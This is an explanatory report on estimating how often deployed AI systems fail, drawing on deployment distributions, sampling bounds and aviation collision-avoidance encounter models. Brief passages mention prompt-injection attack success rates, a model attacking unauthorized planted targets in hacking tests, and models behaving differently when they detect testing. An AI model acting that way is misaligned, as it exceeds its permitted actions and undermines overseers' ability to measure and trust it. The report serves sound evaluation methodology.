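# Estimating How Often AI Systems Will Fail in Use: Deployment-Distribution Models and the Aviation Precedent

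## What it takes to turn test results into an incident rate

An incident rate is the expected number of failures of a defined kind per unit of real use, such as crashes per million miles or, for a chatbot, replies that break a content policy per million replies. Before releasing an AI system, developers mostly test it on selected cases, either with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with scored results, or through red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. These tests don't measure how often such cases come up in use, so estimating an incident rate also requires a model of that use. Civil aviation engineers already estimate collision risk this way, combining statistics on how aircraft encounter each other with simulations of how a collision-avoidance system responds.

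A model's failure rate on a test can differ greatly from its failure rate in use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.948 on a set of challenging conversations about sexual content, which means that about 5.2% of its answers broke the policy. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI forecast disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of the model's replies, a rate about 74 times lower. OpenAI had built the challenging set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The scores were also a poor guide to whether the new model would do better or worse than the previous one in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored very slightly higher than GPT-5.5, which got 0.944, but the forecast rate of disallowed content in ordinary traffic rose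 by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

A red team wants to know whether a failure is possible and how to trigger it, and one success answers both questions, however much effort it took. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, an introduction to testing autonomous systems without examining their internals, distinguishes between searching for any sequence of disturbances that ends in failure (called falsification), searching for the most likely such sequence, and estimating the probability that a failure will occur. Unlike falsification, estimating the probability of failure requires some estimate of how probable the disturbances are, because the result is an average weighted by those probabilities.

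The number that red teams report is usually an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this fraction as an estimate that depends on a distribution over harmful requests, the conditions under which the attacker works, and the criterion for success. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the system stays the same.

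An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how many attempts it covers. A prompt that works 2% of the time will work at least once in 50 independent tries about 64% of the time, and a red team could truthfully report either figure. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 curated attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5%, which is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts gets through. Multiplying that rate by a count of single attempts would overstate the number of failures.

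### The scenario sum

Attack success rates are still useful, because they estimate one of the two factors in an incident rate. The central identity is:

incident rate = Σ P(scenario) × P(failure | scenario)

A scenario is one situation the system can meet, described by the user's request, the preceding context, the tools and the permissions. P(scenario) is the probability that a given unit of use presents that situation, and these probabilities together form the deployment distribution. P(failure | scenario), the conditional failure probability, is the chance that the system fails when that scenario occurs. Σ means adding up the products of these two probabilities over all scenarios. For the sum to be correct, the scenarios must not overlap and must together cover all use, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

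An attack that succeeds 30% of the time but occurs once per million conversations contributes 0.30 × 0.000001, or 0.3 failures per million conversations. An ordinary context that makes up 5% of use, and in which the system fails 0.1% of the time, contributes 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 failures per million, about 167 times as many. Yet a red-team report would lead with the attack, and a benchmark score for the ordinary context might round up to 100%.

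The comparison assumes that the failures are of the same kind. If the attack yields instructions for a weapon and the mundane context yields a rude reply, the 50 and the 0.3 should not be compared directly, and it makes sense to compute a separate rate for each kind of failure. The frequency of an attack can also change quickly. If someone publishes the attack and it spreads to one conversation in 10,000, its contribution rises to 30 per million even though the model has not changed.

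Real figures can go into the same sum. If OpenAI's forecast of 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol is right, conversations as hard as those in its sexual-content benchmark can make up at most about 1.3% of turns, because at the benchmark's 5.2% failure rate they would account for the entire forecast. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI has also published how often the scenario occurs. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of messages indicate a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania, and an update to GPT-5 raised the share of desired responses from 27% to 92%. Multiplying these figures gives a fall from 73 undesired responses per million messages to 8. This result holds only if the conversations used to measure the 92% resemble those users really have, which we can't tell from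 the percentage alone.

Every rate also needs an exposure unit to be counted against, such as a flight hour, an assistant turn or an agent task. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where crash counts can be used to estimate risk only if we know how much driving produced them. Similarly, a chatbot with ten times the users of another will have about ten times the failures if the two are equally reliable. Exposure data is usually missing for AI systems, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes collecting it in public registries of deployed systems, task-hours or tool calls.

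The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the volume of use. At 50 failures per million conversations, 100 million conversations would produce an expected 5,000 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula and lists independence between queries among its assumptions. The expected count requires a stable average rate but not independence. Independence affects how far the actual count may differ from 5,000, and the difference can be large when failures cluster, for instance after one trick goes viral.

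### Estimating the rate by sampling

Nobody can write down every scenario a chatbot will meet. Monte Carlo estimation gets around the list. The tester draws n scenarios at random from the deployment distribution, runs the system on each, records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and takes the average. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA presentation, write it as

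estimated rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure. Common scenarios turn up often in the draw and rare ones seldom, so the weights take care of themselves. OpenAI does something close to this when it replays recent real conversations with an unreleased model.

Suppose a tester draws 100,000 conversations and finds 5 failures. The estimate is 50 per million, but another draw might have produced 2 failures or 9. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For 5 failures in 100,000, it runs from about 16 to 117 per million, so the upper end is about seven times the lower. For rare failures, the relative precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is roughly the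 estimate divided by the square root of that number. Reducing it to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures, which would require about two million conversations at a rate of 50 per million.

Often the tester sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate, a result known as the rule of three. With n = 100,000, the bound is 30 per million, or one in 33,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could pass that test with no failures and still produce 300 failures a day.

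| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound, per million | Chance of such a clean run if the true rate is 50 per million | Chance if it is 0.3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% | 99.97% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.7% | 97% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.3 | practically zero | 5% |

A test of 100,000 conversations will therefore almost certainly catch the mundane context from the earlier example and almost certainly miss the attack. OpenAI puts the floor for its replay method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that a run of a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of catching even one such failure is about 10%.

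Drug regulators have long used the rule of three to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial suffered; *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule's conditions are easy to break in AI testing. Test results must be independent, but one person's turns resemble each other, so 100,000 turns from 2,000 users carry less information than 100,000 turns from 100,000 different users. The tester must also choose the number of tests beforehand, because a developer who keeps checking the bound and stops when it looks good loses the 95% guarantee.

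*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that remains valid under this kind of repeated checking. The bound applies to a different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a type of failure not yet seen in testing. The scenario sum omits such failures unless the definition of failure is broad enough to include them.

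### Three sources of error

The first way to get a rate wrong is to draw too few samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test can therefore miss failures even when its queries come from the right distribution. This error is the easiest to deal with, because a tester can calculate its likely size and reduce it by running more queries.

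More samples do not help when they come from the wrong distribution of scenarios. Suppose the mundane context makes up 5% of real use but only 0.5% of the test set. The estimate will then center on 5 failures per million, when the true rate is 50. With ten million samples, the tester would expect about 50 failures and report a 95% interval of roughly 3.7 to 6.6 per million. The interval is narrow, but its center is too low by a factor of ten, and the tester could not detect the error from the interval itself. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement. They find that the problems with red-team comparisons are mainly problems of validity.

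Results with no failures need the same caution. In one test, OpenAI planted tempting but unauthorized targets around very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A rule-of-three bound on Astra's result would apply only to that test, and OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

The remaining source of error is a simulation that doesn't match real use, or a grader (the model or person that labels each output as a failure or not) that makes mistakes. When failures are rare, small flaws in the grader can greatly distort the measured rate. If the true rate is 50 per million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, the measured rate is about 1,050 per million. If it instead misses half the failures and flags no harmless outputs, the measured rate is 25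 per million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked whenever a study reports "zero events", and the same question applies to AI tests that find no failures.

The simulated setting can also distort the estimate, because its tools may return different results from the live ones or it may lack the released product's filters. The model may also notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, count this among the main reasons most evaluations reveal little about how often failures occur in use. They also note that errors from the simulation and from the choice of conversations can partly cancel out. A forecast close to the observed rate may therefore be accurate partly by luck.

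### Why aviation is the precedent

Engineers who design collision-avoidance systems faced a simpler version of the same problem. Near mid-air collisions are too rare to count in test flights, and staging them would be dangerous. But radar records how aircraft move, so engineers could use that data to build encounter models, which estimate how often each kind of close encounter occurs. They could then run the collision-avoidance system through millions of simulated encounters. Together, the models and simulations supply both factors of the scenario sum. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) describes rigorous analysis with encounter simulations as a requirement before new collision-avoidance technology goes into service.

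## How aviation turned radar records into a model of encounters

The most direct way to test a collision-avoidance system would be to replay close encounters from radar recordings. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) write in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that this would be enough if radar data were unlimited. But near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, are too rare to supply the millions of test cases engineers want. In 2007 and 2008, US radars recorded about 1,600 encounters a day that involved at least one aircraft under air traffic control and might have been relevant to a collision-avoidance system. Few came close to a collision. The vertical gaps clustered around 500 feet, so replaying the recordings would mainly show how often the system raises needless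 alarms.

Encounter models make up for the shortage of dangerous cases because a computer can draw new encounters from them, including combinations of movements that no radar recorded. Each draw specifies where two aircraft start, how fast they fly and what maneuvers they would make over about a minute if no collision-avoidance system intervened.

### From 1,683 encounters to 427,367

Researchers used the early models to help develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend when they risk colliding. MITRE, a nonprofit US research organization, built the first model in 1984 and updated it in the early 1990s. It used 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites, and its simulated aircraft could climb and descend but not turn. That was enough to study the altitude changes TCAS instructs pilots to make, and the model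 supported the US rule requiring TCAS on larger transport aircraft.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, then developed three-dimensional models to support TCAS requirements worldwide. One model of this generation was based on 2,387 encounters from six radar sites. In these models, an aircraft could make only one maneuver in each dimension. For example, it could go from level flight into a descent but could not then climb.

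In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory for new encounter models. Regional jets had become more common since the last US model, and aircraft at high altitudes now flew with less vertical spacing. Unmanned aircraft would also encounter small planes flying without air traffic control, and the older models left out encounters with such planes. The laboratory's 2008 model used data from 134 radar sites and 427,367 encounters, about 250 times as many encounters as MITRE's model.

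The larger dataset showed that aircraft often maneuver several times in one encounter. This matters for testing because the tracking software in a collision-avoidance system lags slightly behind events, so an intruder that changes course twice is harder to avoid. The new model let vertical rate and turn rate change every second.

### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

When at least one of two converging aircraft is in contact with air traffic control, a controller has usually noticed the conflict and told a pilot to act. The movements of the two aircraft then depend on each other, and engineers call the encounter correlated. In an uncorrelated encounter, no controller has intervened and the aircraft come close by chance. Examples are an encounter between two small planes whose pilots rely on looking out of the window, and any encounter with an aircraft that has no transponder, the radio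 unit that answers radar with an identifying code and an altitude.

Models of correlated and uncorrelated encounters need different data. For correlated encounters, modelers have to find pairs of aircraft that came close to each other, because separate tracks would not show how one aircraft's movements depend on the other's. Lincoln Laboratory searched nine months of radar data for such pairs. For uncorrelated encounters, modelers only need to record how single aircraft fly and pair them at random. Recordings from one week in December 2007 and one in June 2008 supplied 74,000 flight hours.

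Transponder codes helped separate the two groups. US pilots who fly by sight and receive no air traffic control service typically set their transponders to 1200, while controllers give each aircraft under their control its own code. The correlated model covers encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one uses a code from a controller.

### Standing in for aircraft that radar sees poorly

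Aircraft without transponders were difficult to represent in the uncorrelated model. Radar can pick up reflections from them, but these are hard to tell from clutter and usually give no altitude, so modelers can't work out how fast the aircraft climb. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used code-1200 traffic as a stand-in because both groups consist largely of small planes that fly low and maneuver often. In *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008), the laboratory compared the stand-in with tracks from radar reflections alone and judged it representative of conventional aircraft without transponders. Because those tracks lack altitudes, the comparison could reveal little about climbs and descents.

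The stand-in fails for most balloons, gliders and ultralights, which fly quite differently from powered planes. These aircraft are also the least likely to have transponders. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite an FAA survey in which more than 71% of light-sport aircraft, 85% of gliders and 95% of lighter-than-air craft had no transponder.

The laboratory used satellite-navigation tracks for these aircraft, which many pilots upload to websites to compete or to share their flights. It built nine separate models from more than 96,000 tracks and some additional sources, including models for paragliders, hot-air balloons and skydivers. *Encounter Models for Unconventional Aircraft Version 1.0* (Edwards, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) describes this work. Competition flights may not be typical, although the speeds in the data matched what engineers expected of each type of aircraft. A more serious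 limitation is that pilots choose which flights to upload, so the tracks can show how a glider moves, but not how many gliders are in the air or how often another aircraft will meet one.

### From radar returns to encounters

Building the correlated model required a lot of selection to get from raw radar data to a usable set of encounters. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes each step. Between December 2007 and August 2008, more than 120 radars recorded about 21 million flight hours of aircraft using codes assigned by controllers and 2.9 million hours of code-1200 traffic. Software joined each radar's returns into tracks, then merged different radars' tracks of the same aircraft. If a merge failed, one aircraft could appear as two flying side by side and be mistaken for an encounter.

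The software then searched for pairs of aircraft on course to come dangerously close. It used a looser version of the rule by which TCAS declares a threat, so that the search would keep every encounter in which TCAS might act. To check the search, the team compared its results with 52 days of TCAS alerts received by one radar. The search had caught 20 of the 23 alerts with positions for both aircraft.

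| Stage | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Coarse search | 5,156,995 |
| After stricter tests of distance and data quality | 943,386 |
| After removing pairs in which both aircraft used code 1200 | 599,794 |
| Removed: special-use airspace, such as military training areas | 51,984 |
| Removed: formation flights | 125,003 |
| Removed: approaches to parallel runways | 10,940 |
| Final set | 411,867 |

The final set is slightly smaller than the 427,367 encounters in the journal article. Formation flights made up a fifth of the encounters that reached the last stage. Because pilots in formation fly close together on purpose, the software removed pairs that stayed within half a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically for 45 seconds. Keeping these pairs would have raised the encounter rate and added many aircraft flying side by side to the simulations.

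Most encounters above 18,000 feet were hard to classify because they took place over special-use airspace but above its upper limit. The radar data could not show whether they were military exercises that had strayed out of their zone, which the model should exclude, or conflicts between military aircraft and passing traffic, which it should include.

The model is supposed to describe how aircraft move before any collision-avoidance system intervenes, but some of the recorded pilots were probably following TCAS instructions. Earlier modelers had tried to remove such maneuvers by hand. That was impractical with hundreds of thousands of encounters, and the data did not show which aircraft carried TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues left the maneuvers in and expected little bias, partly because US pilots responded to TCAS instructions relatively rarely.

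Software then cleaned the tracks by deleting physically implausible jumps, smoothing the remaining points and filling in one position per second, since radars update only every 5 to 12 seconds. It described each encounter with 16 variables, covering the 40 seconds before the closest approach and the 10 seconds after it. The variables include altitude layer, airspace class (a legal category that distinguishes the zones around busy airports from other airspace), speed, turn rate, vertical rate and the distances at closest approach.

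Finally, the software sorted continuous values into bins. The correlated model uses nine bins for vertical rate. One covers −400 to 400 feet per minute, which is roughly level flight, and the next covers climbs of 400 to 1,000 feet per minute. Binning loses some detail but makes it possible to estimate probabilities by counting.

### Predicting the next second

The model builds an aircraft's path one second at a time. It treats flight as a Markov process, meaning the probabilities for the next second depend only on the present state, not on how the aircraft got there. A single table listing the chance of moving from every possible state to every other would need hundreds of millions of probabilities, far more than the radar data could supply.

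A dynamic Bayesian network uses several small tables instead. The network is a diagram in which each variable is a node, with arrows pointing to it from its "parents", the variables its probabilities directly depend on. In the uncorrelated model, an aircraft's vertical rate in the next second has three parents: its current vertical rate, its altitude layer and its airspace class. The current rate matters because a climbing aircraft usually keeps climbing, and airspace class matters because aircraft climb and descend more near airports. The model draws the next vertical rate using only these three values.

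The probabilities come from counting. Suppose that vertical rate had only three bins, and that radar had recorded the following transitions in one airspace class and one altitude layer (the counts are invented):

| Vertical rate now | Descending next second | Level next second | Climbing next second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Level | 6 | 980 | 14 | 1,000 |
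| Climbing | 0 | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The simplest estimate of the chance that a level aircraft starts to climb is 14/1,000, or 1.4%. Lincoln Laboratory adds 1 to every count before dividing, so that transitions missing from the data remain possible. The estimate here becomes 15/1,003, or 1.5%. The addition has a larger effect elsewhere in this small table, where it gives a descending aircraft a 1/103 chance of switching straight to climbing every second. With real data the effect is almost zero, because the counts are much larger. For level flight in the lowest altitude layer, the correlated model has about 7.7 million recorded seconds. The aircraft began to descend in the next second in 0.20% of them and began to climb in 0.14%.

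### Choosing the arrows

Each added arrow splits the data into more rows. With four altitude layers and four airspace classes, the invented table would become 16 tables, each with fewer observations. But if an arrow is missing, the model loses a real relationship. Without an arrow between turn rate and vertical rate, for example, it would generate aircraft that turn hard while climbing steeply, which rarely happens.

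The number of parameters, the probabilities that must be estimated from data, shows how quickly complexity grows. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 2.0* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) lists bins that reproduce the parameter totals published for the 2008 uncorrelated model. Vertical rate and turn rate have seven bins each, and acceleration has five. A row with seven bins needs six parameters, because the seventh probability is 1 minus the sum of the others.

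- With no arrows, each of the three variables has a single row, for 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 parameters. An aircraft's vertical rate would then be drawn afresh every second, whatever it had been before.
- With every possible arrow, there is a row for each combination of airspace class, altitude layer, airspeed, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate, or 4 × 4 × 8 × 5 × 7 × 7 = 31,360 rows. Each needs 7 × 7 × 5 − 1 = 244 parameters, for a total of 7,651,840.
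- The network that Lincoln Laboratory chose has 9,296. Vertical rate needs 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 rows of six parameters, or 672. Turn rate has an additional parent and needs 4,704, and acceleration accounts for the other 3,920.

Small planes mostly fly straight and level, so many of the largest network's 31,360 rows would have few observations or none, even though the 74,000 flight hours contain about 266 million seconds.

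To choose between networks, the laboratory used a Bayesian score, which measures how probable the radar data are under a given set of arrows:

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) ∫ P(D | θ, G) p(θ | G) dθ

Here G is the set of arrows, D is the data and θ stands for the probabilities in the tables. The integral averages over all possible values of θ instead of using only the best-fitting ones. An additional arrow adds unknown probabilities to average over, so it raises the score only if it improves the fit enough to make up for them.

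For a row with two possible outcomes, seen a and b times, the integral equals a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!. Suppose that at each of two altitudes, low and high, a level aircraft stayed level in 9 observations and began to climb in 1. Without an arrow from altitude, the two groups share one row with counts of 18 and 2, which gives 1/3,990. With the arrow, each group has its own row, and the product is 1/12,100. The simpler network's score is about three times higher. Now suppose that at high altitude the aircraft instead stayed level once and began to climb 9 times. The shared row then has counts of 10 and 10 and gives about 1/3,900,000, while the separate rows still give 1/12,100. In this case, the arrow raises the score by a factor of about 320.

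Kochenderfer and colleagues published the scores of several candidate networks for the second-by-second movements in the correlated model. The scores are logarithms, so the best score is closest to zero.

| Arrows | Parameters | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | −90,986,115 |
| 4 | 288 | −9,826,752 |
| 10 (chosen) | 7,200 | −9,822,334 |
| 11 | 10,080 | −9,834,130 |
| 14 | 43,200 | −9,856,175 |

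Nearly all the improvement comes from the first four arrows, which link each aircraft's vertical rate and turn rate to their own values a second earlier. The other six add only 4,418 points to a gain of 81 million. Because the scores are logarithms, 4,418 points is still overwhelming evidence for including those six arrows, but it doesn't show how much they matter for collision risk.

A high score also shows only that a network is better than the others tried. The 2008 papers call the 9,296-parameter network optimal, but Weinert and colleagues report that the comparison covered fewer than 20 structures, all picked by hand. For the 2013 version, they checked about 290,000 of the 2,097,152 possible structures for second-by-second movement, and they say the highest-scoring one may still not be the best.

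### Generating and checking encounters

To generate a correlated encounter, a computer first draws the starting conditions from a separate Bayesian network, beginning with variables such as altitude layer and airspace class. It then draws new vertical and turn rates for each second. It picks an exact value at random within each bin, except that the bin around zero always gives zero, so that level aircraft don't wobble. Finally, it positions the two flight paths so that the aircraft pass each other at the distance and angle it has drawn. Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the generated encounters with the radar data on features they had not built into the model. The aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of the radar encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. They closed in on each other slowly in 0.34% of the radar encounters and 0.56% of the generated ones.

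They took these results as evidence that the model is realistic. However, both differences are about three times the standard error for 10,000 draws, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The model produces about 65% too many slow-closing encounters, a type that TCAS handles less well. These encounters are rare enough that the effect on an overall risk estimate may be small, but a study of how TCAS handles them would need to correct for the excess.

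By the end of the nine months, additional encounters were changing the probabilities in the tables by less than 0.0001, so collecting more data of the same kind would have made little difference. It also would not have filled the gaps at low altitudes, which the radars covered poorly, especially in the western United States. The encounters recorded in the lowest layer clustered around the radar sites.

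### Later versions and extensions

Weinert and colleagues updated the uncorrelated model in 2013 because designers of unmanned aircraft wanted to test systems that keep aircraft well apart. These tests simulate up to about five minutes of flight instead of one, which is long enough for small errors in the data to build up into unrealistic paths, so the team cleaned the data more strictly. In one example, radar had lost an aircraft for more than 600 seconds, and the software had filled the gap with about 50 nautical miles of invented flight. In another, the tracker had switched from one aircraft to a different one and recorded an impossible burst of speed. The new version split tracks at such points. It drew on 229 radars and about 295,000 flight hours, and it added a variable for geographic region so that one model could also cover islands and offshore areas.

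The earlier correlated model did not represent the set approach and departure paths that aircraft follow near airports, so a separate model was needed there. *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* (2022) describes the positions of aircraft relative to the runway and to each other. Its developers trained separate versions on FAA radar data and on data from the OpenSky Network, which crowdsources its receivers, to see how the biases of each source affected the result. Radar detects more types of aircraft, but the receivers cover some places that the radars miss, such as Martha's Vineyard. The model covers only encounters in which at least one aircraft is taking off or landing in a straight line. The developers excluded the busiest class of airspace, though they think the model may partly apply there.

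Unlike airliners, small drones had little recorded traffic from which to build a model. According to *em overview*, the guide to Lincoln Laboratory's open-source encounter models, a US research panel working on drone safety needed models of drone behavior and of low-altitude airspace. The models of piloted aircraft are Bayesian networks trained on recorded flights, but the drone model is not. *Revised Encounter Model for Europe* also lists the lack of data on real encounters with remotely piloted aircraft as a limitation. Until such data exist, it assumes that these aircraft trigger collision avoidance in much the same way as piloted ones.

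## From simulated encounters to an estimate of collision risk

To measure a collision-avoidance system's effect, engineers simulate each encounter drawn from the model at least twice, with and without the system, and count the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in each case. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it.

### Simulating one encounter

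A run with TCAS repeats a loop every second. A sensor model first converts the true positions of the aircraft into what the equipment would measure. For example, the other aircraft reports its altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, depending on its transponder. The TCAS software tracks these measurements and issues an advisory if it detects a threat. A pilot model then determines whether and how fast the pilot responds, and a model of the aircraft's motion calculates the new flight path, which changes the next measurements.

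Most studies use ICAO's standard pilot, who waits five seconds after the first advisory and then accelerates at 0.25 g toward the required vertical speed. Suppose a level aircraft is told, 20 seconds before the closest approach, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. With the standard response, it gains about 340 feet by the closest approach. If the pilot waits ten seconds, it gains only about 210 feet.

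Suppose that 100,000 simulated encounters contain 1,000 NMACs without the system (all numbers are invented). With the system, 80 of these still happen, which engineers call unresolved NMACs. Another 20, called induced NMACs, happen only with the system, because an advisory brought together two aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. The risk ratio is (80 + 20) / 1,000, or 0.1. A system with 10 unresolved and 90 induced NMACs would have the same risk ratio, so safety studies report the two parts separately.

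### From a risk ratio to a collision rate

The risk ratio says nothing about how often aircraft meet. Getting from simulations to a rate takes a chain of three factors:

collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × P(NMAC | encounter) × P(collision | NMAC)

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that there is one encounter per 1,000 flight hours and that 1% of encounters lead to an NMAC when no system intervenes. That makes one NMAC per 100,000 flight hours. A system with a risk ratio of 0.1 reduces this to one per million. If one in ten NMACs is a collision, there is one collision per ten million flight hours.

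The encounter model and the simulation supply only the middle factor. The encounter rate comes from counting encounters and flight hours in radar data or, when aircraft meet by chance, from estimates of traffic density. The rate must use the same definition of an encounter as the simulation, because a looser definition counts more encounters, but a smaller share of them end in an NMAC.

The last factor depends on the size and shape of the aircraft. A study described by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023) estimated it for small drones and four types of crewed aircraft, using software that detects when two three-dimensional shapes touch. The usual NMAC limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically are far too wide for two small drones, so researchers proposed limits of 50 and 15 feet. RTCA, a US standards organization, adopted these limits in a standard for drone collision avoidance.

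Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, estimated the first two factors with Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model. They counted 393,077 encounters in about 24 million flight hours, or one every 61 hours. Without TCAS, 0.31% of encounters led to an NMAC, or about 51 NMACs per million flight hours. With TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft and both pilots responding in the standard way, the rate fell to 0.8 per million, a risk ratio of 1.59%. If one pilot ignored the advisories, the rate was 4.9 per million, and TCAS induced 44% of those NMACs.

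Regulators need absolute rates to judge whether a risk is tolerable. FlightGlobal reported on a European analysis of two weaknesses in the previous version, TCAS 7.0. The software was sometimes too slow to reverse an advisory that was no longer working, and pilots sometimes misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed". According to the analysis, these weaknesses created a risk in European airspace equivalent to one mid-air collision every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate. Version 7.1 addressed both problems.

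### Published results for TCAS and ACAS X

Espindle and colleagues compared their risk ratios with earlier results from a European encounter model:

| Equipment and pilot response | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS 7.1, both pilots respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS 7.1, one pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS 7.1, its pilot responds | 12.29% | 22.1% |

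The US figures come from 500,000 encounters. Sampling encounters at their natural frequency would have produced only about 25 NMACs when both pilots respond, so the team sampled dangerous encounters more often and weighted the results to correct for it. The European runs included the improved reversals but not the new wording of the advisories.

TCAS appears to do worse in Europe partly because fewer aircraft there were flying level (35% to 55%, compared with 60% to 75% in the US model), and climbing or descending aircraft are harder for TCAS to track. But the European studies also found only one encounter every 431 flight hours. When one pilot ignores the advisories, the European risk ratio is twice the US one, but the estimated NMAC rate is lower, at about 1.3 per million flight hours compared with 4.9 in the United States.

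ACAS X is a family of newer systems, and one of them, ACAS Xa, is the intended replacement for TCAS on airliners. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results that compare it with TCAS 7.1:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory correlated model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
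| A second large set, called SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| Encounters that need a timely reversal | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

The comparison includes no baseline for aircraft without a system, so it does not yield risk ratios like those above. It also omits the assumed pilot response, which could matter a great deal. The TCAS rate of 2.18 NMACs per 10,000 encounters is more than four times the rate that Espindle and colleagues' figures imply when both pilots respond.

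Eurocontrol's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) estimates that ACAS Xa is 16% to 24% safer than TCAS 7.1 with the standard pilot response, and about 47% safer when one pilot does not follow the advisories. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories. However, TCAS was slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

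Eurocontrol simulated as many close encounters as would be expected in about 30 billion flight hours. The simulation skipped the flying between encounters.

### Optimizing and testing on similar models

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they specified a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots and a penalty for each undesirable outcome, and a computer used dynamic programming to work out which advisory to give in each situation. Stroeve describes this procedure in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*.

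The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether an NMAC has happened, and works backward in time. At each step it considers every combination of relative altitude and vertical speeds, and picks the action with the lowest expected total penalty from then on. If the penalty is 10,000 points for an NMAC and 10 for an advisory (invented values), an advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than 0.1 percentage points. The aircraft carries the results in a large lookup table.

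The quality of the table therefore depends on the model behind it, as Kochenderfer and colleagues pointed out in 2008, when this approach was still experimental. If real pilots respond more slowly than the modeled ones, the table will recommend some maneuvers too late, and a test that assumes the same fast pilots will not reveal the problem. Designers also adjust the costs after each round of simulations, which can gradually fit the system to the simulator. Stroeve argues that regulators should therefore test the system with models that the designers did not use.

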